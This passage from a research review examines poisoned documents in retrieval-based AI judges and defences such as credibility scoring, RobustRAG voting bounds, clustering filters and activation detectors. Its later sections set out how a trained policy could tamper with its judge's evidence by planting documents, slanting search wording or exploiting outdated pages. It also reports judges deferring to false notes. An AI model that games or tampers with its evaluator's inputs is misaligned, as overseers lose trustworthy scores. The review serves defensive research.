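With no defence, the model scored 49.9% without the false document and 19.3% with it. Putting correct credibility scores in the prompt recovered 95% of that loss, and putting estimated scores there recovered 63%. CrAM recovered the whole loss with correct scores but less than half of it with estimated ones. Deng and colleagues had reported that CrAM also beat the alternatives when GPT-3.5 estimated the scores, but here it did worse than writing the estimated scores in the prompt. Dropping low-scoring documents worked as well as labelling them.

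Credibility ratings also contribute less to ReliableRAG's score than the table suggests. A version that skipped the rating step, but still split the documents into facts and built chains, scored 37.8%, and estimated ratings added only 2.5 points. They added 2.3 points on a second question set and made no real difference on a third. They mattered more in the version that answers from whole documents, adding 8 to 9 points on all three sets.

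The ratings were of mixed quality. When the scoring model compared a genuine document with a false one, it gave the genuine one the higher score about 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For single facts, the figure was 67%. That probably understates the model's skill, because the test counted every fact from a false document as false, including the true ones.

All these estimates come from a favourable case. The genuine documents are Wikipedia articles, which the scoring model has probably seen in training, and the model rates each fact from its own knowledge, as instructed. It may well have learned when Donald Duck first appeared, but it can't have learned how many people were hurt at a particular junction last year. A judge needs to search for facts of the second kind because the model doesn't already have them. Hwang and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that estimate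 credibility from a model's existing knowledge.

### Sources that resist a fair weight

Weighting sources by domain works poorly for sites where anyone can write, which Liu and colleagues found AI search often cites. A single weight for Reddit would apply to both a traffic engineer who lives near the junction and an account that the builder hired. A developer can instead treat each account as a separate source, which the method of Hwang and colleagues allows, but most accounts have made few claims that anyone can check. If an account has been right on nine out of ten claims, its true reliability could plausibly be anything from about 55% to nearly 100%.

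The same method has worked on real accounts with a longer record. Hwang and colleagues collected 388 fact-checked claims by one politician, 104 by another and 244 posts by an account that shares breaking news, then estimated each source's reliability by searching Google News. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, and the true shares of accurate claims were 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. The system judged about 94% of the politicians' claims correctly but only 80% of the news account's posts, because there was less coverage to check recent posts against, and there would be even less for a local subject such as a small-town roundabout.

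An attacker can also exploit a source's good record by buying an old website, paying a respected one to publish an article, or taking over somebody's account. It is unclear how often attackers do this to mislead AI systems, but the marketing firm that Liu and colleagues hired posted from established accounts. Hwang and colleagues warn that reputation is not the same as reliability, and that a reliable source can suddenly spread falsehoods if someone hacks it.

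Errors from misplaced trust multiply across sources. Suppose five sites with clean records report no harm, and the judge sets p at 0.01 for each and treats them as independent. The judge then gets a ratio of about 1,500, but if there is an even chance that one buyer controls all five sites, the correct ratio is 1.6. The judge can limit such errors by setting p according to what is at stake in the case, because ten years of accurate football results don't show how a site behaves when a builder offers it money. Hwang and colleagues also suggest updating reliability estimates continuously, which would help after a site's new owner has been caught lying, but not with the first lie.

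New honest sources have the opposite problem. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave sources of unknown type a λ of 0.35, below the 0.40 for user-generated content. Suppose a new road-safety charity publishes its own count of injuries at the junction, and the page has a similarity of 0.85 to the query. It scores 0.30, so it ranks below a forum post with a similarity of 0.80, which scores 0.32. The weight given to such a source may never rise. When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon simulated weights that change with feedback, source types that never reached the top five kept their starting weights.

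This harm comes from applying the weight to the ranking. If the judge instead reads the charity's page and discounts it when reaching a verdict, the page still contributes some evidence. At p = 0.5, one report has a ratio of 1.58, but five independent reports have a combined ratio of about 10. A low weight applied at the verdict moves the ratio towards 1 and never turns an honest report into evidence for the other side. However, the judge then has to read more pages, including more planted ones.

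Scores that come from a language model also inherit its mistakes. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, studied this in teams of AI agents, most of which were trying to mislead the rest. After each question, a judge model rated the team's answer and each agent's contribution, and the system adjusted the agents' credibility for the next question:

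new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

Here η sets the speed of learning, and the reward runs from −1 for a bad answer to 1 for a good one. The scores usually improved accuracy, even with three misleading agents out of five. But when the researchers replaced the judge, GPT-4o mini, with the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, one team's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 54%. A wrong rating also harms later answers, because it raises the credibility of an agent that misled the team and so gives it more influence.

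A better scorer helps. In a simplified version of ReliableRAG, replacing GLM-4-Flash with the larger Qwen3.5-35B as the scorer raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 34.4% to 41.3%. However, Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that if a stronger model is available for scoring, it may be simpler to give it the whole task.

That argument is weaker for a judge that looks things up, provided the scorer rates a document's publisher rather than the truth of its claims. A model can have learned that councils compile collision records without having learned this year's figures, and Yao and colleagues found that models rank websites by authority fairly well from their names alone. For the roundabout, the scorer would then have to confirm that the page is the council's and that the council compiled the figures itself instead of copying them from the builder's completion report.

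## Can a judge resist planted documents without knowing which they are?

Credibility weights help only if the judge can tell which sources are credible. Another approach is to limit how much any one document can change the verdict, so the judge doesn't need to know which one was planted.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a defence that does not need to identify the planted documents, and proves limits on what an attacker can do to it. RobustRAG has the model answer the question separately from each retrieved document, or from small groups of documents, instead of putting them all in one prompt. It then combines the answers.

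When a model reads each document separately, attacks like CorruptRAG and MONOLOGUE lose their advantage, because the model answers from each genuine document without seeing the planted text that describes it as outdated.

### How many votes can an attacker change?

The simplest case is a verdict with a few fixed options, such as yes or no. Each document produces one vote, and the answer with the most votes wins. An attacker who replaces one document can at most take a vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If v₁ and v₂ are the votes for those two answers, the leading answer survives any m replacements when:

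v₁ − v₂ > 2m

Suppose eight pages about the roundabout split seven to one in favour of "safer". Replacing two of the seven with planted pages for the other side leaves the vote at five to three, and replacing three produces a tie.

An attacker who adds pages has less control, because new pages push out the lowest-ranked ones. Xiang and colleagues therefore count only the votes of the top k − m genuine documents and require a lead of more than m among them. In the example, if the single "not safer" vote came from the lowest-ranked page, three added pages would push it out along with two others. The vote would then be five to three, and the verdict would hold.

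The 2m rule also works in reverse, which is more useful to a judge that already has the documents. If at most m of them are planted and the lead is more than 2m, replacing the planted ones with genuine documents could not change the verdict.

Many retrieved documents don't address the question. RobustRAG has the model answer "I don't know" for these and leaves those answers out of the vote. A judge that retrieves ten pages may therefore have only three votes to count, and even if all three agree, the result can withstand the replacement of only one.

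### Combining written answers

Votes are harder to count when the answers are free text, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues combine such answers in two ways.

One method extracts keywords from each separate answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. A keyword counts once per answer, however often a planted document repeats it. The model then writes a final answer from the common keywords alone, without seeing the documents again. If n answers remain after the "I don't know" responses are removed, a keyword must appear in at least this many:

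μ = min(α × n, β)

For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. With ten usable answers, a keyword must appear in at least two of them, so one planted document can't introduce a new keyword alone. With five, the threshold falls to one, so a single planted document is enough.

The other method combines the answers as the model writes them. At each step, the model uses each document separately to estimate the probability of every possible next token, and the system adds up the estimates for each token. No document can add more than 1 to a token's total, so an attacker who adds m documents can close a gap of at most m between the two leading tokens. For longer texts, if the gap is below a set threshold, the system uses the token the model would have written without any documents.

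### What the guarantee covers

Xiang and colleagues tested the system on about 100 questions per collection. Each question came with ten retrieved passages, one of which the attacker controlled. On multiple-choice questions about the news, they could prove that the answer would stay correct for 69% to 71% of questions, depending on the model. For short written answers, the figure was 26% to 38%. These figures hold for any text the attacker might write, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

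RobustRAG does better against known attacks than its guarantee requires. On the short-answer news questions, PoisonedRAG's texts led an undefended Mistral model to give the attacker's answer 80% of the time. With RobustRAG, the rate fell to between 11% and 15%. The keyword version still answered 72% of the questions correctly under attack, although the guarantee covered only 38%.

The guarantee depends on the assumed number of planted documents, and it covered no questions when half of the ten passages were planted. Xiang and colleagues argue that the number is usually small in web search because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top-ranked sites. That may be true of well-covered subjects, but Liu and colleagues bought posts cheaply, which suggests that an attacker could plant several pages on an obscure subject.

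A stable verdict can still be wrong. If seven honest pages repeat the council's provisional collision figures, the judge will reach the wrong verdict by a safe margin. Xiang and colleagues need genuine documents and the correct answer to calculate their published rates, so a developer can measure those rates on old cases but not on a case the judge is still deciding. A developer can run the 2m check on a live case, but it shows only that the verdict is stable.

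The vote also treats every document as a separate source. A judge could instead group pages by publisher and give each publisher one vote. Then m would be the number of publishers an attacker controls. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) extends Xiang and colleagues' approach by using search rank or other signs of reliability to select documents, and it gives its own proofs. Xiang and colleagues had avoided such signals because attackers can manipulate rankings and dates.

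### Questions that no single page answers

Reading documents separately works badly when the answer depends on combining them. The roundabout judge may need separate pages for collisions before the change, collisions afterwards and traffic. None of these pages alone shows whether the junction became safer, so the model should answer "I don't know" for each. If a planted page states a conclusion outright, the answer drawn from it could then be the only vote.

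In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested RobustRAG's keyword method on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article. Without an attack, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model answered 78% of the questions correctly when it read the documents together, 54% with RobustRAG and 57% with no documents. With one planted document, RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer to 27% of the questions, compared with 9% on Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 50% on HotpotQA and 27% on Natural Questions.

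The loss in accuracy varies by model. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that RobustRAG lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 55% to 44% with Vicuna-7B but did not lower it with Mistral-7B.

Putting more documents in each group reduces the loss of accuracy but leaves fewer votes to count. With three passages per group, Xiang and colleagues eliminated a 7-point loss on the news questions, but their guarantee was weaker. They also suggest breaking a complex question into simpler ones and voting on each. For the roundabout, the judge would vote separately on the number of collisions before, the number after and the change in traffic. An attacker could then concentrate on the sub-question with the fewest genuine pages, much as Fact2Fiction does.

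### Choosing a typical set of documents

Tan, Zheng and colleagues also aim to limit each document's influence, but they compare vectors instead of taking a vote. Their method, PRA-RAG, from July 2026, retrieves eight documents and forms all 56 possible sets of three. It turns each set into a vector and looks for the one at the centre of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the sets. It then averages the vectors of the three documents in that set, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and the model answers from the average.

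The method relies on most sets being free of planted documents. With K documents, sets of size n and ε planted documents, this requires:

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n documents from K. With one planted document among eight, 35 of the 56 possible sets of three are clean, which is a majority. With two, only 20 are clean, so the condition fails. A seven-to-one vote would still have the same outcome if two documents were replaced.

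With Mistral-7B and a single planted text from PoisonedRAG, the attack succeeded on 1% to 3% of questions under PRA-RAG and 9% to 24% under RobustRAG. PRA-RAG also took about 6 seconds per question instead of 26. But under attack, it answered only 37% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 56% for RobustRAG. With Vicuna-7B, however, PRA-RAG was more accurate than RobustRAG.

PRA-RAG's guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's because it limits how far the averaged vector can move but doesn't show that the answer stays correct. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the limit under PoisonedRAG averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean no similarity. A vector that moves that far could have a very different meaning.

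The proof that the method picks a clean set also assumes that sets with planted documents lie apart from the clean ones. An attacker could undermine that assumption by copying a genuine report and changing one figure. A model that answers from an averaged vector can't quote the page that decided the verdict, which is another reason for a judge to be cautious.

### Texts that resemble each other

Other defences try to find the planted documents by looking for signs of an attack. The most common sign is similarity, which the clustering defence tested on Fact2Fiction also used.

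TrustRAG sorts the retrieved texts into two clusters and discards a cluster whose members are suspiciously alike. It also checks how many words the texts share, to avoid discarding a genuine document grouped with a planted one. The model then writes down relevant information from its training, compares this with the remaining texts and bases its answer on the more reliable source.

A single planted document has nothing to resemble. Zhou and colleagues tested this case with the same Mistral model:

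| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with no documents | 57% | 70% | 70% |
| Attack success, no defence | 68% | 51% | 43% |
| Attack success, clustering only | 54% | 40% | 44% |
| Attack success, clustering and comparison with memory | 13% | 11% | 12% |

Most of the protection came from the model's memory, which already contained the answers to more than half the questions. A judge can't rely on its memory in the same way for a question about the roundabout.

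Clustering can also remove good evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that this model lost no accuracy when there was no attack, but *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that TrustRAG's accuracy dropped in many settings, usually by more than 20%. TrustRAG's first stage often discarded every retrieved text, even when all were genuine.

Results also depend on the clustering algorithm. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which introduced the RAGDefender filter, compared three algorithms on Natural Questions. The average attack success rate was 6% with the best and 44% with the worst. An attacker who knows about the filter can also make the planted texts less alike. *GuardRAG* (2026) tests its own clustering defence against an attacker who uses the defence's responses to pick five texts that are spread further apart but still rank well.

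*GuardRAG* also shows that retrieving more documents helps little without a filter. Retrieving ten instead of five lowered attack success only from 76% to 74%. In RobustRAG, however, extra documents strengthened the guarantee because each one added a vote that the planted texts couldn't influence.

*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid discarding good documents by removing a document only when two filters both flag it. One looks for tight clusters. The other has a language model list the people, things and relationships in each document, then compare their structure with that of ten documents the researchers checked by hand for each question set. Genuine documents tend to connect their facts to each other, while a planted text may make an isolated claim. A later stage checks each surviving document against the question, the other documents and the model's own knowledge.

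With GPT-4o and a poisoning rate of 20%, the attack succeeded on 1.0% to 5.5% of questions. At 100%, it succeeded on at most 2.4%, and the system still answered 82% to 89% correctly. Many of those answers probably came from the model's memory, since it had so little genuine evidence to read. When Si and colleagues removed the later stage from a Mistral model at the 100% rate, attack success on HotpotQA rose from 8% to 56%. When they removed the two filters instead, it rose to 25%.

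Requiring both filters to agree before a document is removed protects honest documents, but it means an attacker has to get past only one. A single planted page forms no cluster, so it should survive the first stage however strange its contents are. A well-written page with a chain of invented evidence might also pass the comparison of structure.

### Signals inside the model

A developer with access to a model's internals can also change which parts of the prompt affect each other, as Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) do in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*. Normally, as a model processes a document, it also draws on the documents before it. Their method blocks those links, so the model processes each document separately but still uses all of them when it writes the answer. Like RobustRAG, the method keeps the documents separate during reading,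 but it doesn't produce separate answers or offer RobustRAG's guarantee.

The method does not identify planted documents, so it works even if they don't resemble each other. Dekel and colleagues tested it on 1,000 questions from each of three collections. Against a single planted document, it consistently outperformed the other defences they tested. Against several, it worked best when combined with a filter. The method reduced accuracy when there was no attack, but a short period of extra training recovered the loss.

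Dekel and colleagues also found that planted documents were more effective the closer they were in meaning to the genuine ones. Many systems list their sources, so an attacker can often see the genuine documents and choose the planted text that most resembles them.

In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes the prompt. The network used the activations at the last token of the prompt in every layer to distinguish correct answers based on genuine texts from the attacker's answers based on planted ones. Across five models and three question sets, the method detected 97% to 99.9% of the attacker's answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7% of the correct ones.

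Those two cases leave out much of what a judge would encounter, such as a wrong answer based on a page written in good faith but now outdated. The network may partly detect conflicts between the planted text and what the model learned in training. If so, it would work less well on subjects that training didn't cover. The network was also trained on known attacks, and Tan, Luan and colleagues accept that attackers could adapt to the published method. They suggest retraining the network as new attacks appear.

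### Tracing an answer to the words behind it

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for words that push the model towards the same answer in several documents. Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each token x_i in a document affects the probability that the model will begin with y, the phrase "Yes, the answer is:":

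influence(x_i) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to x_i

A token is influential if a small change to it would change that probability a lot. TRACE picks out the most influential words and phrases in each document and keeps those that recur. It then repeats the measurement with each of these as the expected answer, and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur.

With a balanced setting and five planted texts per question, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary searches. It also usually revealed the answer the attacker wanted, so a human reviewer would know what to check. But honest sources can also give the same answer as each other, and the false alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages stated the correct answer.

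False alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose attackers target 100 of a judge's 10,000 cases. TRACE would catch 88 of them but also raise about 1,300 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alarms would be real. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using it to select cases for further checks, not to block answers automatically.

TRACE can miss a lone planted document, because in the balanced setting a phrase has to recur in four of the five retrieved documents. Attackers might also avoid it by wording the same false answer differently. The researchers add that results may differ for true-or-false questions, which many judges use.

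### Blocking pages that anyone can edit

A simpler defence is to exclude sites that host user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech blocked eight of them, including Reddit, in the research agent Co-STORM and reran their 176 questions. Blocking stops attacks through those sites, but not through a compromised news site or a forum missing from the list.

The agent did not search for replacements, so the average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The average score that a grading model gave the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues call this a loss of quality but warn that such scores mostly reflect how well the agent writes and may miss the value of first-hand experience. For a judge that counts votes, having fewer sources also reduces the largest possible lead, so blocking forums could make it easier for an attacker to change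 the verdict through the remaining sites.

Their lighter checks were unreliable. They compared 300 genuine snippets with 300 that contained planted text, using three measures of how predictable the wording was. The best measure scored 0.675, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The planted text was also more fluent, so a filter that removes unusual wording would mostly discard genuine posts.

Checking the finished report did not work either. The attack changed only a sentence or two, so an altered report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to each other. In practice, the developer would not have the clean report for comparison. Screening every retrieved page with a language model would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many planted texts it would catch.

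### When the judge should abstain

No method of combining documents can recover the truth if most of the relevant documents are planted and the judge has no other information. Xiang and colleagues say that their own defence needs the useful genuine documents to outnumber the planted ones, because otherwise even a careful person who had only those documents would get the answer wrong. Planted documents are most likely to outnumber genuine ones in data voids.

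A judge can follow the 2m rule and abstain whenever the lead is too small. To withstand m planted documents, it then needs at least 2m + 1 documents that address the question, even if they all agree. Three unanimous pages are enough for m = 1, and five for m = 2. If the roundabout judge finds two pages that say "safer" and one that says "not safer", it should abstain even for m = 1.

The rule fails if the judge underestimates m. Suppose the only pages about the roundabout are five favourable ones that the builder posted under different names. A judge that allows for two planted pages will see a unanimous vote of five and approve the advice. To prevent this, the developer could require at least one source that outsiders can't edit, such as the police collision records, and have the judge abstain when it can't find one.

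Abstentions also have to count against a system, because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it could avoid every attack by refusing every question.

Reading each document separately gives some protection against the blocker documents that Shafran and colleagues studied. A blocker can make the model answer "I don't know" when it reads that document, but not when it reads the others. Conflicting evidence is harder to deal with, because a cautious rule makes abstention easier to cause. With a vote of seven to one and m = 2, the judge rules because the lead of six is more than four. If one planted page replaces a page in the majority, the vote becomes six to two and the judge abstains. An attacker would need to replace four pages to reverse the verdict. When the judge abstains, it should therefore report the answer from each page, so that a person can check the two pages in the minority.

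## By what routes could a trained policy affect the documents its judge retrieves?

The builder and the councillor each want a particular verdict on one roundabout. For the policy that recommended it, the verdict also affects future answers, because training makes a policy more likely to repeat whatever its judge scored highly. If some answers score higher because they affect the judge's evidence, training reinforces them just as it reinforces answers that score higher because they are better. This can happen even if the policy has no goal of winning approval and no information that a judge exists.

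A policy could affect the evidence in four ways. It could put evidence in its own answer, word the answer so that the judge's search returns favourable documents, prefer answers supported by existing documents that are wrong, or write something in a place the judge later searches.

### Evidence in the policy's own answer

Anything the policy writes in its answer reaches the judge without passing through a retriever. The judges that were fooled by fabricated citations in earlier tests couldn't look anything up. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded but Not Immune* that judges that gather their own evidence also often defer to unsupported statements, although they should find such statements easier to ignore.

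In one experiment, four judges could inspect an AI agent's work with tools, such as by running code or querying a database. A false note was added saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had otherwise got right. In one case, a judge confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows, then gave the migration a failing verdict.

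In between 67% and 75% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the note. More evidence would probably not have helped, since these two judges changed their verdicts somewhat more often in the runs where they investigated longer.

A policy would have less influence on the judge than the researchers did. The note had its largest effect in the judge's instructions or in a message at the end, where a policy normally can't write. Its effect was about half as large in the record of the agent's work, which a policy does write. On four of the five sets of tasks, the note was more effective at making the judge fail good work than at making it pass bad work.

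Citing a source can also backfire. Khurana and colleagues found that fabricated citations lowered the error rate on false claims by 6.5 to 13.9 percentage points in three of the seven models they tested, as if the citation had prompted a closer look, and raised it by up to 4.6 points in three others. These models were answering prompts, not judging, but if judges vary in the same way, whether a policy learns to add references or omit them would depend on the judge it is trained against.

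### Wording that changes the search

How much an answer's wording can affect retrieval depends on the judge's query. The judge that Badshah and colleagues built searches with the user's question, which the policy doesn't write. Chen, Asai and colleagues retrieved passages relevant to each response, so the policy's words affected which passages came back. If an agent reads the answer and then writes its own queries, the answer's wording can affect retrieval only indirectly, through those queries.

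In the roundabout case, the judge would retrieve pages about traffic flow if the policy promised shorter queues, and collision figures if it promised fewer injuries. If the builder has published glowing reports about queues, the policy could score better by promising shorter queues, even though the council asked about accidents.

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, measured how much a slanted search text changes the results. They used a fact-checker that has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim, then searches for real documents that resemble it. For each of 500 claims, they had the model write one article supporting the claim, one refuting it and one giving both sides. Of all the documents that the supporting or refuting articles retrieved, only 42% appeared in both sets of results. The final verdicts still changed little.

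That stability may depend on the document store. The claims came from AVeriTeC, whose stores hold so much relevant text that different searches could find different documents pointing to the same verdict. If only four or five pages about a junction exist, missing one could affect the verdict more.

The wording of a question can also affect how a model reads the documents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that models answering health questions agreed with the established answer most often when the question assumed it, less often when the question was neutral, and least often when the question assumed the opposite. A wrong assumption often outweighed helpful documents. If a judge turns a policy's confident claim into its search question, the claim's slant could therefore affect both which documents the judge retrieves and how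 it reads them.

### Answers that wrong documents already support

A policy can also gain from wrong documents that nobody planted, such as outdated pages. Ouyang and colleagues found these in search results about as often as current ones. Suppose a judge rules on 100 answers and follows an outdated page on 10 of the questions. A policy that always gives the current answer scores 90, and one that gives the outdated answer to those 10 questions scores 100. Training on these verdicts would teach the policy to repeat the mistakes in the judge's sources.

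This is hard to detect because the policy does nothing suspicious. Its answer matches a genuine page from a respectable publisher, and a person who checks the judge's evidence will find that page at the location the judge cited.

A related problem arises when the policy recommends actions, because some actions attract more favourable coverage than others. When a town builds a roundabout, the builder publishes a completion report and the council holds an opening ceremony. Retiming the traffic lights might prevent more accidents, but perhaps nobody would write about it, and the judge would find no evidence that it worked. A policy rewarded for successes the judge can confirm would therefore learn to recommend roundabouts, even where retiming the lights would prevent more accidents.

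### Writing where the judge will search

A policy that can only answer questions cannot directly add a document to the judge's store. An agent with tools may be able to post on a website, edit a shared file or save a note in a memory that the judge also searches. An agent with a web account could in principle get new pages into AI search results, as outsiders can.

A trained policy could also get people to write the documents. Advice to a council to build a roundabout might reasonably include advice to tell residents about its benefits. If the council follows both suggestions, the judge will later find a page on an official website that repeats the policy's claims and exists only because the policy recommended it.

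Models can learn to write documents that retrievers rank highly. *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to rewrite documents and rewards it according to how each rewrite changes their search rankings. The method is meant to help people find relevant documents, and the model needs no access to the retriever's internals. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) applies similar training to the text snippets that AI search summarises. Both studies rewarded the skill directly, so neither shows that a policy would learn it while being trained for something else.

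### Changing the judge or changing what it reads

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, provide the standard theory of how a learning system might interfere with its own reward. They distinguish between tampering with the reward function, such as the program that computes the score, and tampering with the information that the function receives. In simplified form:

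O = O(S; Θ^O) and R = R(O; Θ^R)

S is the true state of the world, O is what the reward function observes, and R is the reward. Θ^O determines how the world appears in the observations, and Θ^R determines how the reward function scores them. For the roundabout judge, S is what happened at the junction, O is the set of pages the judge reads, and Θ^R covers the judge's model and instructions. Editing those instructions tampers with the reward function, while planting a page changes Θ^O, so the same number of collisions produces different evidence.

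In one example of input tampering, an agent earns a reward for each diamond its camera shows in a goal area. The agent can bring diamonds there or stick pictures of diamonds on the lens. The reward function works as designed in both cases.

On one definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would raise its observed reward. A diagram of what affects what can show where such goals are possible. An ordinary reward-maximising agent can act on Θ^O, which affects O and then R, so it may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs. The path shows only that this incentive is possible, although a missing path would have ruled it out.

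Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent has a reason not to corrupt observations it needs for its own work. That reason disappears if the agent and the reward function receive separate observations. A retrieval-based judge usually searches after the policy has finished, so the policy loses nothing if the judge's evidence is false.

Writing to the judge's store is a clear case of input tampering. A policy might also learn to prefer answers that wrong documents already support. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming rather than tampering, because it leaves the link between the world and the evidence unchanged, and their remedies for tampering don't address it.

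The other two routes are harder to classify. The definition allows some variation in how the reward function's input represents the world, for example when an agent turns its head and the camera turns with it. Choosing words that affect the judge's search is often just as innocent, but inventing a reference in an answer is closer to putting a picture on the camera lens.

None of the four routes changes the reward function as long as the judge stays the same. If a developer later trains the judge on its past verdicts or on the documents it retrieved, a planted page can change the judge. Everitt and colleagues classify interference with a reward function's training feedback as tampering with the function.

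### A bet settled by a map

People have apparently tampered with inputs in this way when money depended on a single source. In November 2025, users of the betting site Polymarket could bet on whether Russia would capture a road junction in the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. According to the rules recorded by Struct, the answer was "yes" if a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, showed any part of the junction in red.

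404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the Institute for the Study of War's map briefly showed a Russian advance that had not happened, that a Polymarket bet paid out, and that the advance then vanished from the map. The institute's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that somebody made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of November 15 to 16, but it does not mention betting, and the motive remains unconfirmed. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts the total wagered at $1.3 million. It also reports that the institute removed a researcher's name from its website on November 18, and that a source said the researcher had been fired.

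Only the map used to settle the bet changed, while the bet's rules and the front line stayed the same. The bet paid out on a temporary error in the map, even though the rules said such errors would not count. A judge with a similar rule needs time to discover an error before its verdict takes effect.

Two cases from 2026 show other ways to put pressure on a source. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (2026), the Israeli journalist Emanuel Fabian describes threats from people who wanted a report to say falling debris instead of a missile strike. More than $14 million in bets depended on the difference, and Fabian refused to change it. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), France's national weather service filed a police complaint after sudden temperature spikes at a Paris airport station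 whose readings settled bets. The French gambling regulator confirms in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) that prosecutors opened an investigation in May.

Polymarket responded to the French case by switching to another airport's readings. This removes the suspect sensor but still leaves each bet dependent on a single station. Similarly, if a judge always relies on the council's collision records, those records become the most valuable thing to alter. Comparing them with data that someone else collects, such as hospital admissions, would at least show when the two sources disagree.

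### Evidence that the judged party can write

*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) offers a simple way to identify checks that are open to this kind of interference. It studies software that tests a website's security by attacking it and then decides whether the attack worked. The software often decides by reading the website's reply, which can be written by the website or by someone who has gained control of its replies.

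Fujiyama and Shamim call a check forgeable if R × K = 1, where R is 1 if material the attacker controls reaches the decision, and K is 1 if the attacker can know what value would settle it. Nine of the 15 checks in their main system were forgeable. The other six relied on safeguards such as a secret the tester had generated or a separate look at what the server had stored. Fujiyama and Shamim then predicted from the code alone which of 16 further checks they could forge. All 16 predictions were correct, but only 13 would have been correct under the narrower attack they had first specified.

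Fixed rules were easier to fool than AI judges. The rule tested was fooled when the attacker controlled 2% of the reply, while the AI judges were fooled at a median of 50%. In one test, two rules that searched for sensitive words reported an exposed password in 88% of cases when the sentence "no password is returned to the client" was added to replies that exposed nothing. The AI judges were open-weight models with at most 16 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better. However, an AI judge that reads an attacker's text is always forgeable by this definition.

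Combining the rule with the group of AI judges didn't help. When a system accepted any finding that either one confirmed, 99% of the attacks succeeded. A retrieval-based judge would have the same weakness if it approved an answer whenever either the answer's own references or the retrieved documents supported it.

Attack success fell from 97% to 0% when the system required either evidence from a channel the attacker couldn't write to or agreement between several checks. The share of findings the system could confirm also fell, from 100% to 18%, because most findings had only one kind of evidence behind them. Fujiyama and Shamim recovered the remaining findings by adding a third verdict that refers a case to a person.

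This protection assumes that the attacker is an outsider. When the website under test is the attacker, it receives the tester's secrets as part of the test, and it could manipulate every check examined from a large public collection. A policy that affects its own judge is in the same position, so the judge needs evidence that the policy can't write even when it knows exactly what the judge will look for. Police collision records meet that standard unless the policy has access to the police database.

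### Who gets the credit for a planted document?

A chance to affect the judge matters in training only if it makes an attempt score better than the attempts it is compared with. In a common method, the policy makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

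Suppose a policy makes eight attempts, each of which would normally score 0.4. One attempt also plants a document that adds 0.3 to the score of any answer it supports.

| Who benefits from the document | Writer's score | Each other score | Group average | Writer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the writer, because no other attempt's judge sees it | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4375 | 0.2625 |
| All eight, because the judge scores them afterwards from a shared store | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
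| Only the writer, because the store is shared but the document supports no other answer | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4375 | 0.2625 |
| Only the writer, and the document costs every other answer 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In general, if the document adds b to the scores of h attempts out of n, including the writer's, the writer's advantage is:

b × (1 − h/n)

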